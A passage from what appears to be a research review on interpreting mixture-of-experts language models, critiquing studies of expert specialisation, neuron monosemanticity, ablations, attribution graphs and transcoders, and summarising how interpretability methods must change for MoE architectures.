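Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, trained classifiers on neurons from 12 language models to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of LaTeX or code. Each classifier used between 1 and 64 neurons. If one neuron is enough to detect a concept, that neuron is more or less dedicated to it. Single-neuron classifiers often had near-perfect F1 scores on MoE experts but did much worse on dense models. They did better still on MoE models with sparser routing. They also did better on OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights per token, than on the dense OLMo-7B.

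Herbst and colleagues selected these scores in a way that favours the MoE models. For each concept, they report the best layer of a dense model but the best single expert in an MoE model (one of 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B). They describe only a training set and a test set, so they seem to have chosen the expert by its test score. They also test each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. A quarter of the 5,000 tokens per concept are for testing, so an expert that receives one token in 16 would be tested on about 78.

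Suppose every classifier in both kinds of model has a true accuracy of 80%, with independent errors. The best of 32 dense layers, each tested on 1,250 tokens, would score about 82% by luck, while the best of 6,144 experts, each tested on 78 tokens, would score about 95%. Real experts differ in quality, so this example doesn't measure the actual bias. But the bias favours the reported result, and it grows with sparser routing, because models with sparser routing tend to have more experts and send each one fewer tokens.

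Filtering by the router can help in two more ways. First, half of the tokens are positive examples before filtering, but an expert may receive mostly positive ones. If 90% are positive, a classifier that labels every token positive has an F1 score of 0.95. Second, the router may remove the tokens that would show that a neuron is polysemantic. A neuron that responds to closing brackets in LaTeX and to commas in French would look monosemantic in an expert that never receives French. This helps anyone interpreting the model, but the benefit comes from the router rather than the neuron.

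A fairer test would choose the expert on separate data and score it on all tokens, counting its neurons as zero on tokens where the expert doesn't run. It would also choose the dense model's group of neurons from as many candidates as there are experts.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) provide some independent support in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They looked for neurons that respond to particular two-word phrases by checking whether a neuron's strongest example contained the phrase. They found such neurons for 20.1% of phrases in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an MoE model, but for almost none in a dense model. The MoE model also has many more neurons, so sparse routing may not be the reason for the difference.

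### What an expert specialises in

Herbst and colleagues also labelled whole experts. For each expert, they showed a language model 20 passages in which the expert wrote most strongly to the residual stream, and asked for a one-sentence description. For most descriptions, a second model could use the description to pick out the expert's passages with an F1 score above 0.8. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and one Qwen3 expert responds to Iranian administrative geography. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects such as biology.

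To check the labels, they wrote sentences to match them. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should run at "the" and promote "room". OLMoE runs only eight of 64 experts per token, so finding that the matching expert was usually among the eight largest contributors to the target word in its layer shows little more than that the router selected it. In the controls, the router left the expert out of 80% of prompts written for other experts, whereas random selection would leave it out of 87.5%. The test supports the labels as descriptions of when an expert runs, because the router selected the expert far more often on matching sentences. It doesn't show what would happen without the expert.

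*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) argues that most experts have several unrelated specialities. Text covers far more topics than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle many. Unrelated topics rarely occur together, so they can share an expert with little interference, much as sparse features can share dimensions. Training also usually penalises uneven use of experts, which encourages the router to spread similar tokens across several of them.

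For each expert, Lasy and colleagues found the 20 SAE features that best predict when the router selects it, then assigned each feature to one of about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's features spanned 11.3 clusters on average in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, while random assignment would give about 16.6. Lasy and colleagues expected the features of an expert with one domain to fall into a single cluster. That standard is strict, since a subject such as medicine could fill several clusters, but some experts combine clearly unrelated features, such as one that responds to both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

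RouterInterp, a method for describing experts, shows a language model examples of 45 features per expert, including cases where the feature was active but the router chose other experts. Its descriptions had F1 scores of 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, compared with 0.38 and 0.31 for Herbst and colleagues' method. Herbst and colleagues report scores above 0.8, but on an easier test. Half of their examples were positive, so always answering yes would score 0.67, compared with 0.26 on the RouterInterp test.

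The two accounts are compatible. An expert could have one neuron for spices and another for C directives. Its neurons would then be easy to interpret, even though the expert as a whole had no single function. Herbst and colleagues also based each expert's label on the passages where its output is largest, which may show only its most prominent function.

Zhuo and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They trained SAEs with about a million features on three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and counted an expert as dominating a feature if it supplied at least 20% of the positive contributions on average. Between 57% and 62% of the features had exactly one dominant expert. One expert's features were largely about Java and another's about front-end web code. But there were about a million features and only 128 experts, so each expert dominates thousands of features, which can cover unrelated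 topics. Very rare features may also appear to have a dominant expert by chance, because only eight experts run on each token.

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, used ablation to test whether experts specialise in Command A+, a model with 218 billion weights. They chose six groups of 16 experts in advance, one each for Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning. They then blocked each group, so that the router had to choose other experts. A group passed if blocking it harmed performance on its own subject at least three times as much as on any other, and more than blocking 16 random experts did. Only the Arabic group clearly passed. Blocking it raised the loss by 1.80 nats per token on Arabic and 0.43 on English. The Spanish and mathematics groups passed under a looser statistical rule, but both results depended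 on the data or the measure.

The study seems to group experts only by number, blocking the same number in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection to expert 30 in the next, so each group may combine unrelated experts and hide real specialisation. Such mixing would normally make a selective effect less likely, so the Arabic result is harder to dismiss.

### Attribution graphs and transcoders

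Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs for 23 short prompts on Gemma 4 26B-A4B, using MLP neurons as nodes instead of transcoder features. Each layer has a shared expert and 128 routed ones, of which eight run per token. One or two routed experts carried most of the routed experts' influence in a layer. The Gini index, which is 0 when experts have equal influence and close to 1 when one expert has all of it, averaged 0.92. Spreading each neuron's influence evenly over the eight active experts would have given 0.62.

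In most layers, however, the shared expert had more influence than all the routed experts combined. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't know whether the routed experts matter less or the method underestimates them. It may underestimate them because gradient-based graphs treat the router's choices as fixed. The graphs show what a selected expert's neurons contributed, but not how earlier features affected its selection.

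They also trained transcoders on one layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. A transcoder with 262,144 features is only about twice as wide as that layer, which has 131,584 neurons across its experts. If it learned one feature for each neuron's positive activations and one for its negative activations, it would only reproduce the existing neurons. The trained transcoder did worse than this, since only 15.8% of its features closely matched a neuron, and these covered 25.6% of the neurons. Starting training from the neurons' own directions raised the figures to 30.7% and 44.0%.

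Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend against transcoders less than four times as wide as the layer, which in practice rules out transcoders for MoE models. Their direct evidence on MoE models comes from one layer, so the advice is preliminary. But a transcoder also has no router, so its features must reproduce both the choice of experts and what those experts compute, and a graph made from those features can't separate the two.

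Standard tools already support at least one MoE model. The page for the open-source circuit-tracer library, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists a cross-layer transcoder for gpt-oss-20b, but this doesn't show that graphs made with the transcoder are accurate.

### What researchers need to add

| Method | Change for an MoE model |
| --- | --- |
| Logit lens, probes, steering, residual-stream SAEs | None |
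| Direct logit attribution, SAEs on a layer's output | None, and researchers can divide the results among experts |
| Ablation of an expert | Specify whether another expert takes its place |
| Activation patching | Compare runs with the router free and with its choices fixed |
| Gradient-based circuit discovery | Estimate the effect of expert switches, or check results by running the edited model |
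| Attribution graphs | Include the router's scores as well as the experts' outputs |

Experts are also a new unit of analysis, with boundaries set by the architecture. Researchers can see exactly which tokens an expert runs on and ignore it on the rest. But an expert is closer to a group of neurons than to a feature, and in Mixtral a pair of experts explained factual recall better than a single expert did. A useful description of an expert would cover both when the router selects it and what it writes to the residual stream.

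The expert that responds to both C directives and spices would be a good test case. If separate neurons handle the two topics, zeroing the "spices" neurons while holding the router's choices fixed should worsen predictions about cooking but leave those about C code almost unchanged. If both get worse, the topics share neurons, and both the expert and its neurons are polysemantic.
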